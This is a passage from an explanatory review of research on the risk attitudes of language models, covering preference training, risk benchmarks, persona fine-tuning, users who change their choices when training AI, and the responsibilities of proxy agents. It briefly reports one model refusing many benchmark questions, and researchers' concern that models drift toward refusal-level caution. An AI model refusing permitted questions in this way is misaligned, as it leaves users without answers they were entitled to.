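Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a newer method that needs no reward model. It adjusts the weights to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the original model. In theory, it leads to the same odds as the older method, which uses a reward model. But if the cautious answer wins every comparison in the data, a larger gap in scores always fits better, and the penalty for departing from the original model no longer limits how cautious the model becomes.

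### What ordinary training does to a model's caution

The ideal test of whether real training has this effect would be to train copies of one model on ratings that differ only in how cautious the raters were. The available comparisons are less controlled. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were base models, trained only to predict text, two were versions of these trained further to follow instructions, and the others were a maths model and a reasoning model.

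Wang and colleagues gave each model a 13-item personal finance questionnaire, on which a higher score means more tolerance for risk. They asked the questions plainly, then with prompts that encouraged caution or boldness.

| Model | Plain prompt | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 |
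| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 |

With the plain prompt, the instruction-tuned models scored slightly lower than their base versions, though all four stayed in the questionnaire's "average" band. The instruction-tuned models also responded much more strongly to the other two prompts. In a separate lottery test, the best-fitting utility formula predicted 94% of the instruction-tuned Llama model's choices and 70% of the base version's. For Qwen, the figures were 83% and 75%. This kind of training therefore seems to make a model's choices more systematic and its risk attitude easier to override, while making it only slightly more cautious.

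It is hard to attribute any of this to human ratings, because instruction tuning changes many things at once. Wang and colleagues also report that models aligned with human feedback fit utility formulas poorly. They seem to mean the maths and reasoning models, whose training differs in other ways, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of human feedback.

OpenAI's later models have been less cautious than its earlier ones. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and various sure amounts. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure counts as risk neutral because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens. If each round of ratings added more caution, one would expect the opposite trend. But OpenAI changed much else between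 these models, so ratings may still have added caution that other changes outweighed.

Ratings might instead make models cautious mainly when the stakes are high. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised a gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million, four recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI became steadily more cautious. Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the expected value to avoid the smallest gamble and about 15% to avoid the largest. GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8%. The researchers consider two possible explanations, which the experiment cannot distinguish. Alignment training may induce caution that grows with the consequences of a decision, and here they cite work by Shumiao Ouyang, Hayong Yun and Xingjian Zheng on ethics and the risk preferences of language models. Or the models may copy people in their training data, who also become more cautious as stakes rise.

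Sun and colleagues suspect that alignment training has narrowed the range of models' risk attitudes by averaging over the people who give feedback. The example of the two groups of raters shows how averaging could erase a minority's attitude. On Sun and colleagues' drone, triage and investment tasks, 100 people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the six models fell within a fairly narrow band. However, six models would probably cover a smaller range than 100 people even without alignment training, and Sun and colleagues did not test any model before and after alignment.

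### Training towards a chosen attitude

A developer can also aim for a particular risk attitude. Wang and colleagues started with a target utility formula, which they imagine a company or user would supply through a survey. They used the formula to choose one lottery from each randomly generated pair, with some random error, and trained each of the six models to make the same choices. They did this with six formulas, including risk-averse and risk-seeking ones and a version of prospect theory.

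They first tried putting up to 40 of the formula's choices in the prompt, but this did not improve the models' predictions. In Ellis and Huang's study, a few choices in the prompt produced most of the improvement. Ellis and Huang used newer and much more capable models, which may explain the difference.

Training worked much better. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, the models matched 58% to 97% of the formula's choices on new lotteries. With DPO, they matched 85% to 98%. Because of the random errors, even a perfect copy of the formula would have matched 94% to nearly 100%. DPO was better in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and formula, often by a wide margin. For example, it raised the instruction-tuned Llama model's match rate from 73% to 92% on a CARA target with α = 0.1.

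A model can achieve a high match rate without learning to weigh risk against gain. Another target agent had α = 2. In the researchers' sample question, one lottery pays $100 or $200 with equal probability, and the other pays $120 with 60% probability and $140 otherwise. If α is per dollar, this agent values the lotteries at about $100.35 and $120.26, barely more than the lowest payment in each. A model could therefore imitate the agent by comparing only the lowest payments.

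The trained attitude carried over to some new tasks. When Wang and colleagues offered four lotteries instead of two, the DPO models matched between 71% and 94% of the formula's choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They also gave some of the models a questionnaire about risks in five areas of life. The model with the most risk-seeking target gave noticeably more risk-seeking answers about money, but its answers about health, recreation, ethics and social life changed much less.

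That model also rated risky situations as less dangerous than the other models did. Training on choices may therefore have changed the model's reported beliefs about danger as well as its attitude towards risk. A developer who wants an investment adviser to take more risks would still not want it to underestimate the chance of a loss.

### Matching a model to a persona

Giving each user of an assistant separate weights would be very expensive, so some researchers train one model to adapt to a description of the user. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested this in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* with two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. They used a larger language model to write 400 personas, half men and half women, with jobs, hobbies and political views.

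Liu, Yang and Tam asked Llama and OLMo for each persona's attitude to investment risk. Llama labelled 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk averse, while OLMo labelled 90% and 16%. The researchers consider this consistent with earlier findings that women are more risk averse on average. But an average difference does not justify treating nearly every woman as risk averse, and an assistant that did so would misjudge many users before seeing any of their choices.

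The differences almost disappeared when the models had to make choices. Liu, Yang and Tam asked each model to play a persona and choose between gambles and sure amounts, then fitted the value function from prospect theory to its choices. For Llama, the exponent for gains was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women. Both exponents are above 1, which indicates risk seeking, even for personas that the model had described as risk averse.

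They then trained both models with DPO. For each persona, the preferred text was a statement that fitted its label, such as one about the thrill of placing risky bets, and the rejected text was one that didn't. They tested the trained models on new personas, some bold about both gains and losses and some cautious about both. We can interpret the results by calculating from the fitted parameters how heavily a $100 loss weighs compared with a $100 gain.

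| Persona | Llama before | Llama after | OLMo before | OLMo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold about gains and losses | 31% | 18% | 99% | 98% |
| Cautious about gains and losses | 28% | 37% | 99% | 99% |

Before training, Llama gave losses slightly less weight when it played the cautious persona than when it played the bold one. After training, the cautious persona correctly gave losses more weight than the bold one did, but still little more than a third of the weight of equal gains. The students Tversky and Kahneman tested gave losses 2.25 times the weight of equal gains. OLMo's weighting of a $100 loss hardly changed, because the changes in its two parameters for losses nearly cancel each other at that amount. Liu, Yang and Tam call their results strong evidence that the method works. The results are good evidence that training can make a model distinguish between personas, at least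 for Llama, but neither model came close to a realistic aversion to losses.

In the conference version of the paper, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) also tested putting examples in the prompt. They credit DPO with an improvement only in the parameters for losses. Wang and colleagues had more success with DPO, probably because they trained their models on lottery choices and tested them on other lottery choices. The persona models learned from general statements about risk and had to apply them to gambles.

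### Does trained caution carry over?

A model that learns caution from small gambles may not be cautious about large ones. According to Dhoot and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models on worked answers to low-stakes questions, each applying constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with α = 0.01 per dollar. The models' caution partly carried over to much larger amounts.

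The large amounts make a weaker test than they seem to. In one question from this benchmark, the model has $70,000 and must choose one of two gambles:

- an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000
- a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000

The first gamble has an expected value of $14,280 and the second $678,800, but the CARA agent takes the first. At these stakes the possible loss outweighs everything else in the formula, so the agent picks the gamble with the smaller chance of that loss. Its certainty equivalents for the two gambles are both close to −$70,000 and differ by about $45. A model could answer such questions correctly by avoiding the gamble with the higher chance of a large loss, without having learned any particular degree of caution.

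Dhoot and colleagues therefore used new test formats to compare their own training from a written description with three methods from Zhang and colleagues. Two of those methods used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked answers, in one case with 300 questions in which the best options were exactly tied. The third used DPO on 600 pairs of answers. One test hid the decision inside a longer task, a second required the model to act through a software tool, a third replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", and a fourth removed the menu of options and let the model divide a budget freely. A fifth used gambles close to the point where the CARA agent is indifferent.

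On the first four tests, the best version of each Qwen model trained from a description gave the CARA answer 90% and 95% of the time on average. The Qwen models trained on worked answers did so between 46% and 57% of the time. For the Gemma models, training on worked answers was as effective as training from a description, or more so. The Qwen result is surprising because the Qwen models had learned less from the descriptions than the Gemma models had on the standard benchmark. Dhoot and colleagues trained twelve versions of each model, and choosing the best of twelve probably overstates how well the method works.

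Some models took too much risk and others took too little. The models trained on worked answers had learned to pick the cautious option from a menu. When there was no menu, they often fell back on the answer format from their training and put the whole budget into the gamble. The larger Gemma model trained from a description had learned to be risk averse, but not how strongly. On gambles near the indifference point, it answered without calculating and was too cautious every time.

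Training for caution also made all four models that learned from descriptions favor immediate rewards more, although their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. This unplanned change matters to Dhoot and colleagues because they want agents to be cautious about resources for safety reasons. It should also worry a developer training an investment adviser, since a preference for quick returns would be bad for anyone saving for retirement.

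Describing what kind of agent the model was ("I am risk-averse") made all four models more cautious than giving rules for particular situations did. Adding worked gambles to the description usually made the training less effective. This is slightly discouraging for learning from observed choices, which are also individual examples, but the worked gambles were part of a description and not the main training data.

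None of these experiments trained a model on real human choices. Wang and colleagues used formulas to generate their lottery choices, and Zhang and colleagues used worked answers to an equation. Liu, Yang and Tam used labels that a model had assigned to invented people, and Dhoot and colleagues used descriptions. Human choices would be harder to learn from because people have different risk attitudes and also contradict themselves, whereas choices generated by a formula contain no Allais reversals unless a researcher adds them.

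### A caution setting for one model

Training usually gives a model one risk attitude for all users. Liu, Wu and colleagues trained a model whose caution users can adjust for each request, although this caution concerns the risk of the model writing something harmful.

Ordinary training maximises the average reward, which lets many good answers make up for a rare terrible one. Suppose one version of a model earns a reward of 1 for nine answers out of ten and −5 for the tenth, while another earns 0.3 every time. The first has the higher average, 0.4. An earlier method maximises conditional value at risk, which here is the average reward over the worst answers. If the developer counts only the worst 10%, the first version scores −5 and the second scores 0.3, so training favours the second.

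In the earlier method, the developer must set the share of worst answers before training. Liu, Wu and colleagues instead drew a random share for each training example and gave it to the model along with the prompt. The model learned to respond to this number, so a user could later choose a small share for medical advice and a large one for creative writing. They tried stating the number in the prompt and also feeding it into a small network that adjusts some of the model's weights. Using the network gave more reliable control. They report that one model trained this way performed about as well as separate models trained for each level of caution.

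The same approach could in principle let one assistant choose cautiously for Kate and boldly for Nate. But Liu, Wu and colleagues trained their model only to avoid bad answers, and a model that rarely writes anything harmful may still recommend a reckless investment. A version for financial decisions would need rewards that depend on how the recommended gambles turn out.

### The attitudes of current models

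A developer who trains a model on a user's choices also needs to know the model's initial risk attitude. Mikaelson and colleagues measured this for nine models, again using sure amounts and gambles at even odds. In one version, the gamble was worth ten tokens on average, and the researchers specified in the prompt who would receive them. When the tokens were for a person or another AI system, the model had to estimate what the recipient would prefer.

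| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The numbers are certainty equivalents in tokens, so lower numbers mean more caution, and 9.5 again counts as risk neutral. Five of the nine models were more cautious for a person than for themselves. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did not meaningfully distinguish between recipients. The caution that Dhoot and colleagues trained into their models was instead weaker for a user's money.

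Most models also became more cautious when the tokens stood for something, such as computing power for an AI system or money for a person. Eighteen of the 20 statistically reliable changes were towards caution.

Most of the newer models treated a realistic decision, such as one about crops or public transport, almost exactly like a gamble over tokens with the same numbers. In four model families, the previous generation was much more sensitive to context. The scenario shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 of 21 situations and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13, but their successors' choices in only one, a decision about a pension fund.

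Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the change to newer models, which tend to calculate the expected value and follow it. Older models usually calculated it correctly too, but other details outweighed it more often. The evidence comes from the models' explanations of their choices, which the researchers acknowledge may not reflect how the models made them. If the account is right, newer models may be predictable because they apply the same formula everywhere, and their behaviour could change when there are no numbers to put into it.

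Claude Opus 5 was the main exception, and was strongly risk averse in six of the realistic scenarios. In the pension example, it had to choose between a fund returning 5.5% a year and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2%. It identified the second as having the higher expected return but chose the first, on the grounds that a shortfall would harm retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns the value of the outcomes more than a dislike of uncertainty. As with Kate's restaurant, the choice alone does not show which of these explains it.

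Opus 5 was also the least stable of the four models that answered many reworded versions of the same question. Its certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time, while the other three models' certainty equivalents did not change. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused a question about its own autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

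### Stable rankings and changing levels

These results seem to conflict with the stable order of caution that Sun and colleagues found in five of their six models. Leaving out the sixth, Grok 4, after seeing the results exaggerates the agreement. But random rankings would agree this well less than once in 2,000 attempts, even allowing for the choice of which model to leave out.

The results conflict partly because the two studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues judged each model's boldness relative to the danger it reported. Suppose a model rates a pension decision as much more dangerous than a gamble over tokens and chooses more cautiously for that reason alone. Mikaelson and colleagues would record a change in its risk premium, while Sun and colleagues would record the same risk attitude applied to a greater perceived danger.

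Rankings can also stay the same when every model's level of caution changes. If three models have certainty equivalents of 9, 8 and 7 tokens in one task and 7, 6 and 5 in another, each is more cautious in the second task, but their order is the same. Sun and colleagues found that the levels at which models switched to safer actions varied between tasks, as did how strongly models reacted to an increase in perceived danger. A user who knows that one model is more cautious than another still doesn't know whether it is cautious enough for a particular job.

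The format of the tasks may also matter. The gambles in the benchmark have stated odds and payoffs, so models that calculate expected values will give nearly the same answers. Models can't do that calculation for a drone in an unknown wind, which leaves more room for them to differ consistently. Sun and colleagues also tested different models, from an earlier generation that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

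These differences do not explain everything, because the models' rankings in the benchmark also changed. Kimi K3 was one of the boldest of the nine models when it chose for itself and the most cautious when it chose for a person. Sun and colleagues did not vary who would bear the consequences within a task, and the rankings they found to be stable might change if they did. Researchers could check by adding a question about perceived danger to the benchmark and seeing whether Kimi K3 rates the same gamble as more dangerous for a person than for itself.

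## People who choose differently because a machine is learning from them

A developer who trains a model on real people's choices needs those people to choose as they would if no machine were learning from them. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, call this assumption exogeneity. Under this assumption, a user's response may depend on the recommendation she sees, but not on the algorithm that produced it. They point to TikTok users who changed how they scrolled once they learned that TikTok used their scrolling to choose their videos. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 750 people used a music player. Listeners who expected personal recommendations adapted their behaviour to what the researchers had told them about how the algorithm learned.

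Kate could do the same with her assistant. Suppose she is happy to risk the fashionable restaurant tonight but doesn't want a month of similar suggestions. She might refuse this one to prevent more like it, and the assistant would then overestimate her caution.

### Giving up money to train an AI

The most thorough experiments on this concern fairness. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones.

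The same researchers described two experiments of this kind in an earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023). Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told one group that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, but did not say what it would learn or how. A webcam icon and a line of text reminded this group about the training in every round. The control group was told nothing about training.

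People who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3) than people who did not. The test statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. They could have done this out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later. The second experiment therefore added a group who trained an AI that only other people would face. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ detectably from each other.

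Participants gave up very little money. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly drawn round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was drawn and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to give up larger amounts. An investor who chose an unsuitable portfolio to influence what her robo-advisor learned would give up much more money.

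Participants in the five 2024 experiments showed the same shift whether or not they could benefit from the trained AI. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that in one experiment, participants still gave up money when the researchers removed the webcam icon to make them feel less observed.

The shift also lasted. When participants came back two or three days later, the researchers told them that their responses would no longer train anything, but those who had trained an AI in the first session kept to their new way of playing. Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit. It is also possible that people had changed their minds about which offers were acceptable, or wanted to be consistent. In each case, a system that learns from choices faces the same practical problem, because telling people that the training is over does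 not restore their earlier behaviour.

### Intuition and deliberation

If people changed their choices as part of a calculated strategy, a developer could try to model the strategy and correct for it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested whether they do by having participants train an AI that would accept or reject offers from them or from other participants in a later session. Someone who wanted to make as much money as possible across both sessions should accept low offers, which would earn her more now and teach the AI to accept her own low offers later. In three experiments, participants instead rejected unfair offers. The researchers take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI.

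That conclusion goes a little further than the result, because a participant who had thought carefully and wanted the AI to promote fairness would also reject the offers. The experiments do count against the idea that people were calculating how to earn the most. In WashU's account of the 2024 study, Kool similarly warns that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and that people may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers without thinking about the consequences.

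Many people never find out how a system uses their choices. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, let some participants choose whether to consent to AI training and whether to read how it would use their data. Most consented, and most did not read the information. Those who consented without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. In a second experiment, detailed notices had about the same effect as brief ones. People who choose to read the notice may already care more about fairness, which could explain part of the difference. Either way, a company that trains on its users' choices will collect data from both readers and non-readers, and should record who read the notice.

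### Training an AI to take risks

None of these experiments involved risky choices. A responder in the ultimatum game knows exactly what she will get, and many people agree on which offers are unfair. There is no similar agreement on how much risk someone should take, so it is hard to predict whether people would take more or less risk when training a machine. Treiman suggests a plausible but unproven example in Government Technology. People might drive especially carefully if they knew they were training a self-driving car, and the car could then be a hazard in a city where other drivers often run yellow lights.

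No published experiment appears to compare people who know their risky choices will train an AI with people who make the same choices without knowing. The lottery study by Ellis and Huang comes close. Before the first 13 choices, they told participants that those choices would be used to set up an agent that would choose for them. But they told everyone, so without a comparison group their results cannot show whether the information made people more cautious or bolder.

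### Gambling while a partner observes

More is known about how people gamble in front of other people. In *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* (Seon and Chung, 2025), 43 participants first chose alone between sure amounts and gambles. They then learned to predict the choices of a cautious partner and a bold one, both supposedly earlier players. The parameters that the researchers gave the partners imply that an even chance of 48 or nothing was worth a sure amount of about 10 to the cautious partner and 26 to the bold one.

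Finally, participants faced their original gambles again. On some trials, the researchers told them that one of the partners would later try to predict their choice and would rate how likeable and trustworthy they seemed. Participants gambled less often when the cautious partner was observing than when nobody was (p = 0.028). They gambled more often when the bold partner was observing, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.072). Without an observer, they chose much as they had at the start, so repeating the task does not explain the change.

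The researchers explain the results with a policy-shaping model, in which a person keeps her own values but adjusts her choices towards those she expects from the observer:

P(gamble) = (1 − ω) · P(own) + ω · P(partner)

P(own) is the probability that she would gamble if she followed only her own preferences, P(partner) is the probability that she would expect the observer to gamble, and ω is how much she relies on the observer. Suppose she would gamble 60% of the time by herself and expects the cautious partner to gamble 10% of the time and the bold one 90%. If ω is 0.2, she gambles 50% of the time in front of the cautious partner and 66% in front of the bold one.

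The policy-shaping model fitted better than one in which the observer changes the person's risk attitude, and better than one in which the observer's likely choice gains extra value. The first two models can make different predictions when the person has a strong preference. If she would gamble only 2% of the time by herself but expects the bold partner to gamble 90% of the time, the policy-shaping model raises her probability of gambling to about 20%, whereas a slight change in her risk attitude would barely affect it.

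Participants therefore seem to have adjusted to the observer without adopting the observer's attitude, unlike the people in the contagion experiments who watched others gamble. The estimates of ω for individuals are rough, however. When Seon and Chung simulated people with known parameters and tried to recover those parameters, the estimates of ω correlated at only 0.43 with the true values, compared with 0.98 for risk attitude. Whichever partner was observing, people who were bold when choosing alone also tended to become bolder, and cautious people more cautious.

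This evidence concerns observers in general rather than AI observers specifically. Participants may have wanted to make a good impression on a person, and might not care about impressing a machine. If people did treat an AI system like a human partner, they would choose more cautiously around a system with a reputation for caution than they do in private. The system would then learn risk attitudes that partly reflect its own reputation.

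The little evidence on machines suggests that what they say affects people's risk-taking more than their presence does. The New Daily (2020) describes an experiment by Yaniv Hanoch and colleagues in which students earned money by pumping up a balloon and risked bursting it. A silent robot in the room made no significant difference. When the robot encouraged them, for example by asking why they had stopped pumping, they burst more balloons but also earned more money. The students had no reason to think the silent robot was learning from them, so the experiment does not settle how people would behave in front of a system that was learning from them.

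### How AI advice changes the risk people take

A system that makes a recommendation before recording a person's choice can influence that choice much more directly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured this with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions in which they bore the investment risk. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants then saw, at random, either an aggressive portfolio generated by GPT-4 Turbo or a more conservative one generated by GPT-4o from the same information, and could revise their own. Half also saw a short rationale, which made no detectable difference.

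On a scale where the conservative recommendation is 0 and the aggressive one is 1, the two groups' final portfolios were 0.37 apart on average, so about 37% of the difference in advice carried over into people's portfolios. Most participants (81%) revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance. The aggressive advice led to higher expected returns and more risk, but there was no detectable difference in the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk.

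This is strong evidence that the advice influenced people's choices, because it was assigned at random. That influence would also mislead a robo-advisor that inferred risk aversion from the final portfolio. Suppose two identical clients would each hold 40% in stocks if left alone. One is advised to hold 60% and the other 20%, and both move 37% of the way toward the advice, ending up with about 47% and 33%. With an expected excess return of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%, the formula in the robo-advising model gives a risk aversion θ of 1.3 for the first client and 1.9 for the second, although the true value for both is about 1.6. The advisor should instead use the portfolios the clients chose before seeing any advice.

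Two smaller studies had less consistent results. In the master's thesis *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk* (Bagnari de Seabra, 2024), 138 people, some with help from a chatbot, played two rounds of a game in which each card they turned over added to their winnings but one hidden bomb erased them. With the chatbot, 28% of players were risk-neutral, compared with 6% without it. After losing the first round, players without the chatbot became more cautious, but those with it did not. The chatbot may have changed their attitude to risk, or it may have just helped them work out that turning over half the cards pays best on average. In *Knowing When to Pass*, people decided whether to bet on a series of basketball games. AI recommendations improved their performance but had only a limited effect on how much risk they took.

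All these results concern choices people made with the machine's help, so they don't show whether the influence lasts. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested this in a simulated medical diagnosis task and found that people who had worked with a biased system repeated its errors when they later worked alone. Nobody seems to have shown the same for risk attitudes.

### When the person and the system both adapt

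If advice does change a person's own risk attitude, the system will be learning from someone it has already influenced. In an example with invented numbers, a person starts with a CARA coefficient of α = 0.02 per dollar, and a system makes recommendations using α = 0.01. In each round, she moves 10% of the way towards the system's value, and the system moves 50% of the way towards hers.

| After round | Person's α | System's α | Difference |
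|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.0190 | 0.0150 | 0.0040 |
| 2 | 0.0186 | 0.0170 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.0184 | 0.0178 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 0.0184 | 0.0181 | 0.0003 |

Both settle at about 0.0183. In general, if the person moves a fraction a of the way each round and the system a fraction b, they settle at

(b · person's starting α + a · system's starting α) / (a + b)

so whoever moves less has more influence on the result. Here the person has changed only slightly. At first she would have taken a sure $29 over a coin flip for $100, and now she would take the flip. If the speeds were reversed, both would settle at about 0.0117, and the flip would be worth about $36 to her instead of $28.

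By the fourth round, the system predicts her choices almost perfectly, and she has little reason to refuse its recommendations. But the developer can no longer tell from their agreement what she wanted at the start. Someone who began at 0.021 with a system at 0.005 would have reached the same point, and so would someone who began at 0.0183 and never moved. The developer knows where the system started and how fast it adapts, but not how far the person moved.

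A record of her earlier, unaided choices would show this. She would have to make them before seeing any of the system's recommendations, and preferably before learning that a system would train on her choices, given how long the effect lasted in the ultimatum game. They should involve real stakes and the same kind of decision, and the developer should store them separately, because a running average would mix them with later choices. Detecting a change as small as the one in the table would take many gambles close to her point of indifference. A dozen choices might show a fall from 0.02 to 0.0117, but probably not a fall to 0.0183.

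After some months, the developer could again ask her to choose without the system, as in the experiment suggested for pairs of a person and an agent. The developer could then compare any change in her choices with the change among people who had never used the system.

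## Whose risk attitude an AI agent should have

A developer with a reliable record of a person's unaided choices still has to decide whether an agent should follow them. In Kate's case the answer seems easy, since she prefers the safe restaurant booking and it is her dinner. Clatterbuck and colleagues generalize this case to a proxy agent, which represents its user. The developer adjusts the proxy to her risk attitude so that it takes the risks she would take. The alternative is an off-the-shelf tool whose risk profile the developer fixes in advance. Kate could then choose between a cautious booking service and a bold one, but neither would learn from her refusals.

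Retirement investing already works like the second model. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab that shows how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014. A conservative portfolio with 30% in stocks would have reached about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one with 80% in stocks about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. An investor can compare the two without anyone estimating her α. The developer of an AI travel agent could publish how many flights each version missed and how long its users waited at airports.

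Which model is better depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's savings, and it pays off. If her caution was only a means of getting money, she has lost nothing. But if she minds having risks taken with her savings, he has taken away something she values, even though she is richer. The second view favours a proxy, as does any job in which the agent stands in for the user, such as arranging meetings in the user's name. People expect a doctor or a travel agent to get good results, but they don't expect either to behave as they themselves would.

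Clatterbuck and colleagues see the appeal of proxies but lean towards tools, because data on individual risk attitudes are poor and some users are reckless. They also describe compromises, such as a proxy with limits or a default risk attitude that shifts partway towards the user's.

However, a menu is only useful if its options differ, and most of the newest models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were close to risk neutral. The researchers worry that models are moving towards two extremes, stubborn risk neutrality and caution so strong that the model refuses to answer. A developer who wanted to offer a risk attitude between these extremes would probably have to create it.

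### What a proxy could learn from

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three sources of data about how people actually behave under uncertainty.

| Source | Strength | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Easy to collect | People misremember, and may describe themselves too favourably |
| Direct observation | Records the same kind of decision that the agent will make | May miss the options the person considered, or read too much into her choice |
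| Population data | Gives a starting point for a new user | Ignores individual differences and can stereotype people |

Self-report works better for general tendencies than for particular events. Few people can say how early they reached the airport on each of their last ten trips. But in a survey of about 22,000 Germans, cited by Clatterbuck and colleagues, a single question about willingness to take risks measured people's general risk attitude fairly reliably.

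Observed choices can be harder to interpret than they seem. If a user books the first flight on the screen, an agent may conclude that she rejected the nine below it, even though she never looked at them. The researchers suggest asking users about some of their choices afterwards. An agent that starts from population averages could also misjudge individuals, like the models that labelled nearly all female personas risk averse.

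They suggest starting with the general question, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and sorting users into five broad classes. For an international flight, the agent would get a user to the airport six hours early if she answered 0 or 1, three hours early if she answered 4 to 6, and one hour early if she answered 9 or 10. It could then adjust to her behavior separately in each area of life, so that her habits at airports would not affect how it handles her investments. In the German survey, people's risk attitudes in different areas were correlated at about 0.5, which supports both the general starting point and the separate adjustments. The suggestion relies heavily on self-report, though, and in the lottery study by Ellis and Huang, past choices predicted new ones slightly better than written instructions did.

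### Who is responsible when a risk goes wrong

Suppose an AI agent gambles with a client's savings and loses them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody may be responsible for harm that an autonomous machine causes, because its developer and user did not control what it did and blaming the machine makes no sense. Clatterbuck and colleagues follow the philosopher Sven Nyholm in replying that such machines seldom act alone. If an adult plans a bank robbery and supervises a child who carries the gun, the adult is responsible, even though the child did most of the work.

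Responsibility for an AI system's actions depends heavily on who supervises it. In 2016, a Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck, and a Google self-driving car hit a bus. If the Tesla driver was told to watch the road and take over when necessary, it could make sense to hold the driver accountable. Google's staff monitored and updated its car, and the company accepted some of the responsibility.

A proxy shifts responsibility towards the user because it takes the risks she would have taken, though she can fairly disown a gamble far bolder than any she would have chosen. If she instead picks a risk profile from a menu, she takes on some responsibility, provided she could see the profile's track record first.

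Asking for a user's approval is not enough if she has no real chance to judge the plan. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, and Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that she believed was working. The official investigation named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety culture, but only she faced charges. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn developers of AI agents against the same arrangement, in which a user approves a plan at the last second and takes the legal blame for it.

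### Choices a person would disown

An agent that copied the panicking investor from the robo-advisor example would sell in every downturn, and she might regret it every time. Even a choice she stands by can mislead an agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that many people would refuse a coin flip that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails, but would be more willing to accept 100 of them. Each flip gains $125 on average, and 100 flips together have only about a 7% chance of losing money.

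If an agent learns from her refusal of one flip and then makes 100 such decisions for her, it will refuse them all, which costs her $12,500 on average. A CARA model can't describe her preferences with any value of α, because under CARA anyone who refuses one of these flips must also refuse 100 independent ones.

A defender of proxies can reply that the agent should show her the total and let her correct it. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly suggest that, after a bad outcome, the agent tell the user that the result had, say, a 20% chance and ask whether she still wants it to make decisions like that. If she sees the figures and still refuses the 100 flips, it is hard to call her choice a mistake without being paternalistic. The reply is convincing for the coin flips, but less so for the investor, who would probably stand by her panicked choice if the agent asked her right after a loss.

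### When other people bear the risk

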